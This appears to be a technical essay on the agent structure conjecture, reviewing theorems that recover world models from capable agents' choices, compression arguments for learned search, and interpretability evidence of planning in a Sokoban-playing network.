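Suppose we test a policy in 1,000 equally weighted environments, where a loss of 0 is the best possible performance and a loss of 1 is complete failure. If we allow an average loss of 0.01, a policy can be perfect in 990 environments and fail completely in the other 10. The limit on average loss then places no constraint on what the policy does in those 10.

The few environments where a policy fails might be the only ones that require any structure. If 990 of 1,000 environments are mazes without loops and the other 10 are mazes with loops, a policy that follows the left-hand wall has an average loss of at most 1%. This policy needs no map, yet it passes any test that allows an average loss of 1%.

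A worst-case bound, which limits the loss to 1% in every environment, would exclude the wall-following policy if it got stuck in even one of the mazes. We can convert an average bound into a worst-case bound, but the average bound has to be much tighter. To guarantee a loss of at most 1% in each of 1,000 equally weighted environments, the average loss must be at most 0.001%. The average bound has to be tighter still if the class of environments is infinite and simpler environments get more weight, as Altair suggests. An environment that takes 30 bits to specify might have a weight of about 2^−30, so a policy could fail there completely and add only about a billionth to its average loss.

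A worst-case premise excludes most real systems, because failing in a single environment disqualifies a system. Training also usually rewards average performance. A theorem with an average-case premise would cover more systems, but it could draw conclusions only about most environments. For example, if the average loss across 1,000 environments is 1%, at most 100 of them can have a loss of 10% or more. Nayebi extends results about world models from worst-case to average-case regret.

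Worst-case bounds don't extend the exact theorems to nearly optimal systems either. The heater with k = 999 has no memory, yet it keeps the room within 0.01 degrees of the target whenever the unheated room would be no more than 10 degrees too cold.

### What an approximate theorem needs

An approximate theorem would limit how far a policy's structure can be from an agent's, given how far its performance falls short of optimal. This requires a way to measure the distance between structures. The Gooder Regulator theorem has only a yes-or-no test of whether the memory is equivalent to the posterior, so a memory that stores a forecast rounded to the nearest tenth and a memory that stores nothing both fail.

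In the ticket example, a natural distance is the difference between the true probability p and the value q that the regulator uses. The loss is (p − q)²/2, so an average loss of ε means a typical (root-mean-square) difference of √(2ε). The typical difference is 0.1 when the average loss is half a penny per offer, and 0.01 when the loss is a hundredth of that. The regulator's values therefore approach the correct ones as its performance improves, although they may still be badly wrong for rare kinds of weather.

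The bound also has to remain useful for large systems. Suppose a theorem limited the error in a world model of n on-off switches to 2ⁿ√ε, where an error of 1 means the model is worthless. For 300 switches, the loss ε would have to be below 10^−180 for the bound to rule anything out. Long running times cause a similar problem because errors accumulate. A model that predicts each step correctly with 99% probability, independently of the others, has a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right.

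Some useful bounds of this kind do exist. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains a theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004. A policy takes an action A in an environment that starts in state X and ends in state Y. The reduction in entropy, ΔH = H(X) − H(Y), satisfies

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A),

where ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any policy could achieve without information about X, whatever the distribution of starting states. The mutual information I(X; A) measures how many bits the action reveals about the starting state. Each bit of reduction beyond what a blind policy could manage therefore requires at least one bit of information.

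The post illustrates this with a game in which a computer picks a random string of five bits and the player enters another. If the two match, the computer outputs five zeros, and otherwise it outputs its own string. A player who sees all five bits can match them every time and reduce the output's entropy from 5 bits to 0. In this game ΔH_blind is 1 bit, so the theorem implies that this player's action carries at least 4 bits of information about the string. The theorem doesn't require the player to be optimal, so it also implies that the action of a player who reduces the entropy by 4.5 bits carries at least 3.5 bits.

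The bound can be loose. A player who sees four of the bits and guesses the fifth reduces the entropy by about 2.2 bits, but the theorem then guarantees only 1.2 bits of information. The conclusion is also weak, because mutual information between state and action is a fact about behaviour. An ordinary thermostat has such mutual information, and the post treats it as probably necessary but not sufficient for a world model.

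### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell study approximate conditions for a different question about internal structure. They consider two observers who make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, and identify when one observer's variable must be a function of the other's. This could help with the problem of finding several world models in one system, since it would show that some variables must appear in all of them.

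Suppose a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, with each bias equally likely, and someone flips it in two batches of 100. Given the bias, the two batches are independent. We can also nearly determine the bias from either batch alone, which reduces our average uncertainty about it from 1 bit to about 0.08 bits. A variable with both properties is a natural latent. The second property holds only approximately here, because we could infer the wrong bias from any finite batch, so a theorem that requires it to hold exactly would not apply.

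To state the approximate version, let X₁ and X₂ be the two batches. Let Λ be one observer's variable and Λ′ the other's, and suppose that

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε, H(Λ′ | X₁) ≤ δ and H(Λ′ | X₂) ≤ δ.

The first condition means that Λ accounts for almost everything the batches have in common. The other two mean that either batch almost determines Λ′. The standard rules for entropy then give

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε + 2δ.

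If ε and δ are both zero, the batches are independent given Λ, and we can read Λ′ off either one. Λ′ must then be independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if Λ fixes its value. When the conditions hold only approximately, the small errors add up. In the coin example, ε is 0, so one observer's variable leaves at most about 0.17 bits of uncertainty about the other's. With batches of 1,000 flips, this bound is less than a billionth of a bit.

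This bound is on a distance measured in bits. It shrinks in proportion to the errors and doesn't include the number of possible states. Wentworth and Lorell present their theorems as robust to approximation error, and also prove that the natural latent conditions are necessary for such a guarantee.

The theorem, however, assumes that the observers have hidden variables and make the same predictions. It assumes nothing about performance, whereas the agent structure conjecture starts from a policy that steers well. Wentworth and Lorell do suggest a connection. They expect systems to represent natural latents often if they have limited capacity to pass information from observations to predictions, or if their reasoning must not depend on any single input. But they present these claims as intuitions and call the conditions a first step.

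### The order of limits

Altair's bound handles near-optimality with a limit, in which ϵ(t, δ, n) should shrink towards 0 as the running time t grows and the shortfall δ shrinks. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, he warns that a limit in several variables may not exist, because the result can depend on the path the variables take.

For example, suppose we measure performance by the average score per step. One policy with no agent structure makes a single avoidable mistake at the start, which costs it one point, and acts perfectly from then on. Its shortfall at time t is 1/t, so it passes the filter whenever tδ is at least 1. If every other policy that passes is a complete agent, the smallest ϵ that makes Altair's bound true is

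ϵ(t, δ) = 1 if tδ ≥ 1, and ϵ(t, δ) = 0 if tδ < 1.

The limit of this function depends on how t and δ change:

| Route | Value of tδ | Value of ϵ |
|---|---|---|
| t fixed, δ shrinks to 0 | shrinks to 0 | eventually 0 |
| δ fixed, t grows | grows without limit | eventually 1 |
| t grows, δ = 2/t | always 2 | always 1 |
| t grows, δ = 1/t² | 1/t | 0 for every t above 1 |

In both of the last two rows, the running time grows and the shortfall shrinks, as Altair wants, but the bound guarantees complete agent structure in one row and none in the other.

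The second row is probably closest to how an engineer would use the bound, which is to choose a tolerance such as 1% and watch a system for longer and longer. The unstructured policy passes this test after 100 steps and keeps passing, so more observation doesn't help unless the tolerance shrinks faster than 1/t.

We could exclude this policy by bounding the total shortfall instead of the average. The policy's total shortfall is always 1, so any δ below 1 excludes it. But a real system that keeps making occasional mistakes has a total shortfall that grows without limit, so the filter would eventually exclude that system too, even if it were an agent. A usable version of Altair's bound therefore has to specify a rate at which δ shrinks as t grows, fast enough to exclude policies like this one but slow enough for imperfect agents to meet.

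## How far the theorems on world models reach

The Good Regulator theorem and its relatives apply only to perfect controllers. Since 2024, researchers have proved theorems about world models that allow the agent some failure, and these are the strongest partial results on the agent structure conjecture. Most of them show that anyone who can observe a capable agent's choices can work out how its environment behaves. This does not settle whether the agent itself contains a model of the environment.

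### Adapting to a changed environment

In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it keeps its regret low under a large enough set of changes to that environment. A causal model represents what affects what, as well as what tends to occur together. According to Nayebi, the theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and that there is a limit on its worst-case regret rather than its average regret.

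*General agents contain world models* argues that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a fixed one. It uses a case like the following. Suppose a machine has a pump and a pilot light that are always on or off together. The pump may power the light, or the pump may get its current through the light. An agent doesn't need to know which to reach new goals with the machine as it is. But if someone removes the bulb, the pump stops only if its current runs through the light, so an agent that has to cope with this change does need to know.

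Altair's version of the conjecture also varies the environment, so its premise resembles Richens and Everitt's. The later theorems keep one environment and vary the goal.

### Reaching many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* proves its theorem for environments that are finite controlled Markov processes, a setting that Cross later adapted for her theorem on lookup tables. The theorem assumes that there are at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that P_ss′(a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, never changes. The agent sees the whole state and never acts at random.

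The simplest goals are to reach one of a given set of states now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can also require particular actions. We can combine goals in sequence ("fetch the key, then open the door") or as alternatives ("repair the machine or find an engineer"). A goal's depth is the number of stages in its longest sequence.

An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best policy for that goal. If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

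The proof is an algorithm that works out the transition probabilities by giving the agent choices between goals. Suppose a robot's attempts to pick up a cup succeed with probability 0.3, and we give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Raise the left arm, then make ten attempts, of which at most k succeed.
- Raise the right arm, then make ten attempts, of which more than k succeed.

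The robot can't affect how many attempts succeed, so it should choose the more likely result, and the arm it raises shows its choice. The probability of at most two successes is 38%, so for k = 2 it should raise its right arm. The probability of at most three is 65%, so for k = 3 it should raise its left. The algorithm increases k until the robot switches arms, subtracts a half from k, and divides by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 2.5/10 = 0.25. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at k = 30 and the estimate is 0.295.

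An imperfect agent may switch slightly early or late, because near the switching point both options are almost equally good. With 100 attempts and δ = 0.2, the switch can come anywhere from 29 to 31, so the estimate is between 0.285 and 0.305. The algorithm recovers all the transition probabilities by repeating this for every combination of s, a and s′. It needs only the policy, and the same algorithm works for every agent and environment that satisfies the assumptions.

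### The error bound

The theorem states that, for any n above 1, the estimate P̂_ss′(a) satisfies

|P̂_ss′(a) − P_ss′(a)| ≤ √( 2P_ss′(a)(1 − P_ss′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt adds two stages to the goal (getting into position and getting the result), and raising an arm adds one more overall, so 50 attempts require a depth of 101. For the robot with P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.42/90), or about 0.068.

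Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. If δ = 0.9 and the depth is 1,001, the bound is about 0.065. An agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate therefore reveals the probability about as precisely as the better agent, if it maintains that rate on goals ten times as deep.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. When δ = 0.1 and the depth is 101, the error for a transition with probability 0.001 can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. The agent might treat such an event as impossible and still satisfy the premise.

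At n = 1, the denominator is zero and the bound gives no information. Richens and colleagues prove that no better bound exists for an agent that is optimal only at goals it must achieve in the next step. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to achieve the goal. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whether the probability of the outcome is 1% or 99%, so the agent's choices put no limit on that probability. Its choices can still show how actions compare. If an optimal agent presses button A instead of button B to open a door, A is at least as likely as B to open it.

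### What the experiments tested

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The average errors included:

| Goal depth setting | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
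|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More training reduced the error at every depth. Greater depth reduced it up to about 100, then made almost no difference, probably because the algorithm was by then recovering the agents' own estimates almost exactly. The remaining error would then be in the estimates themselves, which only more training could improve.

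All the agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The algorithm worked anyway, which suggests that it may need only good average performance from an agent.

The agents in this experiment were built with an explicit world model. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its random walk and used them to plan. The algorithm had no access to these estimates, so the experiment is a fair test of whether it can recover a model from an agent's choices. The experiment can't show whether an agent built without a model would have one.

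### Agents that act at random

Santiago Cifuentes announced an extension of this theorem in a Dovetail talk and published it in February 2026 as *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The extension allows the agent to choose its actions at random but requires δ to be below 1/2.

To see why, suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise. It succeeds half of the time, whatever k is. No policy has a success rate above 100%, so the robot achieves at least half of the best possible rate without knowing anything about cups. An agent with δ = 1/2 may therefore reveal nothing about its environment. The original theorem covers every δ below 1 only because it assumes that the agent can't choose at random like this.

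Random choices also make the bound weaker. For m attempts, it is

√( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = log( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) ).

With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, this is about 0.113, compared with 0.068 for an agent that never acts at random.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. Many different sequences of successes and failures satisfy "at most three successes in ten attempts", but only two satisfy each simpler goal, such as one success or three failures in a row. If the robot's success rate is 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.343, so the robot should choose them over a single success. Four in a row have a probability of only 0.240, so it should choose the success. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the success rate is between 0.276 and 0.318. With more choices of this kind, the error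 shrinks in proportion to log n/n.

### Hidden states

Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when the agent can't see the whole state. Surprisingly, the bound holds even if every state looks the same to the agent.

This is because the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually enter state s and take action a as many times as the goal requires, without noticing. It only has to get its first decision right, when it bets on how often the action will lead to s′. Cifuentes points out that a time penalty might make the theorem false, since wandering would no longer be optimal. The theorem also fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. For example, if every state looks the same, the optimal policies for those goals don't depend on the transition probabilities.

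Nayebi's March 2026 paper does use goals that refer to observations. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible results. The agent bets on whether the result will be in the set, then carries out the actions.

Suppose a robot sees someone put a key in the left or the right drawer and close both drawers, which then look the same in either case. The robot must bet on whether it will find the key if it opens the left drawer, which happens with probability 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other. A robot that is in the same internal state in both cases must bet the same way in both, so it wins half of its bets on average, while the best policy wins 90%. Its regret is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44%. Any robot with less regret on these bets must have some memory of where the key went. Nayebi generalises this into a theorem that an agent can have low average regret on such pairs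 of histories only if its memory distinguishes the two histories in most pairs.

Simple bets don't reveal exact probabilities, because an agent should bet the same way at 60% as at 90%. Nayebi therefore adds bets in which the agent chooses between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.05 if the agent has no regret, and at most 0.15 if its average regret is 1%.

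### Whether the open question is settled

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent in a partly observed environment must learn about hidden variables. Nayebi writes in a later post that the paper resolves this question. The paper describes Cifuentes's result as applying to fully observed goals.

Cifuentes recovers the probabilities of transitions between hidden states, but only from an agent that succeeds at goals about those states. Nayebi recovers predictions of observations, and explains that different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal up to a given depth. Nayebi's result is the more natural answer to the question of what such an agent must be able to predict. It implies that the agent need not learn anything about a hidden variable that does not affect the tests.

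Nayebi also covers the fully observed case, using average regret and allowing random actions. The bound on the average error has one term that shrinks like 1/√n and another that is always larger than the average regret. With an average regret of 10%, for example, the bound stays above 0.1 however deep the goals are.

The paper also shows that even exact transition probabilities leave some causal questions open. Suppose two machines each have two buttons, and pressing either button rings a bell half the time. In one machine, on any given occasion, either both buttons would work or neither would. In the other, exactly one would. No goal can distinguish the machines, because the agent can press only one button at a time.

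Nayebi also derives a form of modularity. If the tasks fall into separate groups, the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that matter for each group. But an undivided memory can do this, so the result doesn't show that the agent has the separate parts that Wentworth's version of the conjecture requires.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that it is wrong to assume a single failure rate for all goals, because all realistic agents have uneven knowledge. For example, a person may know exactly how their own front door works and nothing about the locks on a submarine.

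Lu and colleagues prove that, for any policy that falls short of optimal and any δ below 1, there is some goal at which the policy's failure rate is higher than δ. For example, an agent that completes each stage of a goal with 99% of the best possible probability has, after 230 stages, an overall success rate less than 10% of the best possible. This limits the result of Richens and colleagues, which guarantees an arbitrarily accurate model only for an agent whose failure rate stays at or below some fixed δ below 1 as its goals get deeper. But the proof covers only policies that choose actions from the current state and the goal, so the result might not hold for an agent that remembers earlier events.

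Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. They offer the agent a choice between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. If attempts succeed with probability 0.3, three successes in ten are more likely than either two or four, so an optimal agent switches at r = 3, and the estimate is 3.5/11, or about 0.32. If the transition passes their test for a given δ below 1/2, the error is at most

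1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the new bound is about 0.032, compared with 0.069 from the bound of Richens and colleagues. But the new bound's second term doesn't shrink as n grows, so at n = 1,000 the older bound is better, at 0.022 compared with 0.027.

To certify a transition, the examiner must check that the agent's choices are consistent with the true probability, which requires knowing that probability, or a good estimate of it, in advance. Lu and colleagues suggest getting it from a simulator or recorded data. Their method can therefore be used to audit an agent in a known environment, but not to learn about an unknown one.

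They also show that without such a check, someone who assumed that the agent was competent might recover a false model of the environment. If an agent does badly on a set of goals, we can construct a false model in which the same policy does well.

Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions in a 625-cell maze, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. As in the earlier experiments, the agent planned with an explicit model.

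The main differences between the theorems are:

| Theorem | Random actions allowed? | What the agent sees | Performance required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | no | the whole state | failure rate below 1 on every goal up to depth n |
| Cifuentes | yes | the whole state or part of it, with goals about true states | failure rate below 1/2 on every goal of a given depth |
| Nayebi | yes | the whole state, or observations with goals about them | low average regret on a chosen family of bets |
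| Lu and colleagues | no | the whole state | failure rate below 1/2 on goals about one transition |

### What kind of agent the premises describe

All four papers assume an agent that accepts a wide range of unusual goals. A chess program has only one goal. We can't, for example, ask it to reach a certain position 50 times and get a certain reply at most 17 of those times. It may steer very reliably towards winning without satisfying the premise of any of these theorems.

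The goals in Richens and colleagues' theorem also require the agent to return repeatedly to exactly the same state. This excludes environments with irreversible actions, such as breaking a vase. It is also unrealistic in large environments. With 300 on-off switches, returning to one exact state could take far longer than the age of the universe, though this doesn't affect the theorem because the goals have no deadline.

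Richens and colleagues note that their proof uses only a small subset of the goals, and they expect other families of tasks to work too. Someone would still have to find a family that real agents are good at.

### A model we can recover and a model the agent stores

Richens and colleagues write that their theorem shows that a world model is "encoded in the agent's policy", but not that the agent uses it for anything in particular, such as planning. A policy is a function from histories and goals to actions, so the algorithm recovers the same model from any two systems with the same policy, however differently they work inside.

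Consider three programs for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities:

- A planner estimates the probabilities from 10,000 steps of experience, stores them, and uses them to choose between plans.
- A record-keeper stores only the 10,000 steps. When it receives a goal, it counts the relevant steps, makes its choice, and erases the counts.
- A lookup table stores the planner's choices and consults them without calculating anything.

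The lookup table can be small. With 50 attempts per goal, the algorithm makes 50 queries about each transition, so the table needs 100,000 one-bit answers, or about 12.5 kilobytes. To carry out its choices, it also needs a list of which action to take in each state to reach every other state, which adds at most 400 entries. The table then performs as well as the planner on every goal that the proof uses, and the algorithm recovers the same 2,000 probabilities from it.

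The lookup table does contain the probabilities in a sense. Its 50 answers about a transition are a run of "more than k" followed by a run of "at most k", and the point where they change gives an estimate of its probability. But the program only retrieves the answer to the question it receives, and never uses the probabilities to predict what an action will do.

A cap on length would exclude the lookup table if the agent had to succeed at every goal. Even with two states and two actions, there are 48 basic goals, 2,304 sequences of two, and about 10^693 ways to offer those sequences as alternatives, though many of the resulting goals are equivalent. But the proof doesn't need most of these goals, and later work reduces the number further. Requiring fewer goals extends the theorem to more agents, but it also makes the premise easier for a lookup table to satisfy.

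### The best reply

The strongest defence of these theorems is that nobody can write the lookup table without knowing how the environment behaves, and training can't produce it without extracting the same knowledge from data. Richens and colleagues claim only that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning an accurate world model. That equivalence is enough to support some of their conclusions, such as that an agent can't be reliably capable at long tasks in an environment whose workings it has no way to learn.

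Richens and colleagues recover the agent's world model with an algorithm that is fixed in advance, needs no training, and only locates the point where the agent's choices change. It therefore can't supply knowledge that the agent lacks. This avoids a common problem with flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can find almost any algorithm in a network with random weights, because the map itself can do the computation. Since a network's choices depend on its internal activations, the information recovered from those choices must also be available from the activations.

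This reply refutes the objection that the observer invented the recovered model. It doesn't show that the agent stores the model in a usable form, because the record-keeper and the lookup table pass the same test.

The memory theorem goes further than the others because it establishes something about a system's internal state. Once the drawers are closed, the robot can no longer see where the key is, so it must carry some trace of the key's location. This is true even of a robot that uses a lookup table, since it has to keep track of the history to find the right row. But an agent can satisfy the theorem by recording everything it sees and looking up its bets, without storing any general knowledge of how drawers work.

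If we can edit the system's internals, we can test for a stored model by changing the model and observing the system's choices. Suppose we raise one of the planner's stored probabilities from 0.3 to 0.6. The planner's switching point should move from about 15 successes in 50 attempts to about 30, and it may also choose different routes to other goals. In the lookup table, changing one entry affects the answer to only one question.

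Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence risks being circular. They argue that assuming an agent keeps performing well after someone alters its representation of the world is close to assuming that it has a causal world model. This matters for any theorem that would use the assumption as a premise, but it is less of a problem for experimenters, who can alter the representation and observe how the agent performs.

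## Why there is no comparable theorem for search or for stored goals

In the theorems on world models, an algorithm recovers transition probabilities from an agent's choices, and these can be checked against the environment's own probabilities. The environment contains no search process to compare with an agent's. It determines which plans succeed, but not how a system has to arrive at them.

Suppose a computer directs a van through a city. One program could work out a route whenever it receives a destination. Another could look up each turn in a table that covers every combination of junction and destination. A third could use a table for popular destinations and work out the other routes. All three can give the same directions, so we can't tell from the directions whether a program searches.

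Dovetail's argument for its own picture of an agent has the same gap. On its page *Agent*, the group, much like Altair, expects a world model because a system that succeeds in many environments has to work out which one it is in. But a fixed rule could map the model to an action, and the argument gives no reason to expect separately stored values.

### What counts as search

The key property of search, as Wentworth defines it in *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), is that it is retargetable, meaning that the same process can accept many different goals and return a plan for each.

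Listing whole plans and discarding the bad ones is impractical for most problems, and Wentworth wrote the post because many people pictured search this way. If the van passes 30 junctions with three ways out of each, it has 3^30, or about 2 × 10^14, possible routes. An ordinary route finder instead divides the trip into subproblems. It finds the shortest routes to nearby junctions and uses them to find the shortest routes to more distant ones, so it examines each road at most once in each direction. With four roads at every junction, this takes at most 4,000 checks.

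Heuristics, or rules of thumb, can make search faster still. Wentworth explains that a system can generate them by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If vans didn't have to stay on roads, the shortest route would be a straight line, so a route search can start with junctions that are closer to the destination in a straight line. He thinks people plan similarly. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries first finds a free hour, then picks whichever shop is convenient.

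Commenting on Wentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut objected that the definition is slightly too general. It seems to include the least-squares formula for fitting a line to data, which works for almost any data set and gives one line without comparing it with any other. Sourbut would reserve "search" for algorithms that evaluate proposals. But he also noted that someone with good enough heuristics may consider a single proposal and accept it. Whether that person was searching then depends on what they would have done if the proposal had been bad.

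Other researchers have had the same trouble. *Searching for Search* says that "we don't even know what 'search' is", and that the space of search algorithms seems much larger than the usual examples suggest. Altair's team also spent part of its project on how a planning module relates to search and what a heuristic is, but *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* answers neither question.

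### The compression argument

Wentworth expects training to produce retargetable search because it is compact. His argument extends one from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which describes a learned search process as a highly compressed version of the policy it implements. It has four steps:

- Training favours compact policies. If a policy needs fewer of a network's parameters, the rest can vary freely, so more of the possible parameter settings implement that policy and training is more likely to find it.
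- A system that faces varied problems has to be general. If it is also compact, it will have a few general parts instead of many specialised ones.
- Search problems contain smaller search problems. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle includes a route from Los Angeles to somewhere like Sacramento. A part that accepts any start and destination can solve both, so the system needs only one such part.
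- Heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not on the goal. Straight-line distance is useful for most road trips, so a new destination doesn't require new heuristics.

In the van example, search can save a lot of space. A map that lists the four roads at each of the 1,000 junctions, with 10 bits for where each road leads and 10 for its length, takes 80,000 bits. If the route finder takes another 10,000, the total is 90,000 bits. A full table of turns needs 2 bits for each of the million combinations of junction and destination, or 2 million bits, which is about 22 times as many.

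Thane Ruthenis, whose own argument for the conjecture relies on unfamiliar disturbances, added that if failing at new problems is fatal, there is direct pressure towards generality, whether or not general solutions are compact. Wentworth agreed his post had missed this point.

### The step that needs a theorem

The comparison with a full table covers only one alternative to search. A proof would have to cover all of them. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth explains that his conclusion refers to a probability approaching 1 mainly to allow compression arguments. We can use Altair's filter to state what such an argument would have to prove. Let G be the set of policies that pass the filter, and let S be the members of G that contain a retargetable search process. If training finds each policy with a probability proportional to 2^(−len(π)), where len(π) is its length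 in bits, the theorem would be that

Σ 2^(−len(π)) over S ÷ Σ 2^(−len(π)) over G → 1

as the problems become more varied.

The difficult step, which nobody has completed, is to show that policies without search are so much longer, or so few, that their total probability is negligible. A small difference in length would not be enough, because there may be many more policies without search. Suppose one search policy takes 90,000 bits, and 2^20 policies without search (about a million) take 90,010 bits each. Each policy without search is then 1,024 times less likely to result from training than the search policy, but together they are 1,024 times more likely.

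Researchers also dispute the premise that training favours short policies. Ivan Vendrov objected in a comment on Wentworth's post that ordinary training favours small weights, which is not the same as favouring short descriptions. He added that if most parameters were free to vary, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance dropped dramatically after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that it would be a large effect if even half of the directions were free, and that he had some mathematical hints that small weights and short descriptions might be roughly equivalent.

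Vendrov still became more inclined to expect search, because general methods for generating heuristics exist. But he thought that the argument from reuse applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly. A transformer passes its input through each layer once, so to apply one procedure ten times in a single pass, it needs ten copies of that procedure. (A language model that writes out its reasoning can get around this limit, because it reads its own output back in.)

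### Whether many heuristics could do as well

A table of turns for one destination takes 2,000 bits, so tables for 45 destinations take as much space as the map and the route finder together. With fewer destinations, the compression argument favours tables. Which policy is shorter also depends on the level of performance required. If 40 destinations account for 99% of trips, a policy with 80,000 bits of tables can direct those trips correctly and is still shorter than the one that searches.

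The argument can fail even with greater variety, because heuristics can be general too. Suppose we divide the city into 10 districts, each with 10 neighbourhoods of 10 junctions. Every junction stores the next turn towards each of the 9 other districts, the 9 other neighbourhoods in its district, and the 9 other junctions in its neighbourhood. Each junction therefore needs 27 entries of 2 bits, and the city's 1,000 junctions need 54,000 bits in total. With suitable boundaries, the van can reach every destination, although it may not take the shortest route.

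This policy is shorter than the map and the route finder, and it only looks up turns. Under Wentworth's definition, it arguably contains a search process, because it accepts any destination and produces a good route. Under Sourbut's definition it doesn't, so the policy is a counterexample to the claim that search is the most compact general solution.

Ruthenis's point about new problems is a better defence of search. If a road closes, the route finder needs only a corrected map, while many of the stored turns may now be wrong. But a theorem based on this would have to specify which new problems can arise. If closures are rare, or if a simple rule such as "turn right and carry on" usually gets around them, stored turns may still be good enough.

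There is also evidence that training doesn't always find the compact general solution. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) cites work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that neural networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. Arithmetic has short general algorithms, so if compactness alone determined which solution training finds, we would expect networks to learn one of them.

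### Goals that are nowhere in particular

Now suppose the van always drives to the hospital. A table of 1,000 turns is enough. None of its entries refers to the hospital, so we would have to change many of them to send the van to the station instead. We can discover the goal by following the turns, but we learn only about the van's behaviour that way. A policy trained on one objective therefore has no evident need to represent that objective separately, and for the van, doing so would make the policy longer.

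The best reason to expect a stored goal is that a search process can be reused on subproblems. A process that calls itself in this way has to accept each subgoal as an input, so it has a place to store a goal. But the overall goal never changes, so it could be built into the first call instead. Even a proof that capable systems contain retargetable search would therefore not show that they store their overall goals in a form we could find and read.

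The world-model theorems avoid this problem by giving the policy its goals. The examiner specifies each goal, and the policy receives it as an input at every step, so the policy doesn't have to store it. These theorems are therefore about how a policy responds to instructions. To apply them to a system with one built-in objective, we would have to assume that the system treats its objective as it would an instruction.

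We can prove a little more if the policy receives its goal only once. Suppose the van's computer receives a destination at the start, and two destinations require different turns at the tenth junction even though the observations up to that point are identical. Its memory must then distinguish the two destinations, for the same reason that Nayebi's robot must store which drawer holds the key. But the computer could store a list of turns and discard the destination, so we can conclude only that it stores a goal or a plan. Even if we found a stored goal, the ambiguity between a planner and its opposite would remain.

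### Planning in a Sokoban network

Without a theorem, the best evidence about search comes from studies of how trained networks work internally. Several of these studies examine a type of recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has three layers, which run three times before each move, and it learns by trial and error without a built-in world model or planner.

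Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained simple classifiers called linear probes to predict from the network's activations whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. They did the same for the agent's own movements. The predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, the agent first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

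Bush and colleagues then altered these plans. They designed levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. They changed its activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random changes of similar size:

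| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, using the probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random changes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random changes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The activations therefore help cause the network's later moves as well as predicting them. The plans also improve with time. When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had already reported that the plan becomes longer and more accurate with extra computation, and that waiting helps more on levels with longer solutions. This is good evidence that the network is not a lookup table, which would gain nothing from waiting.

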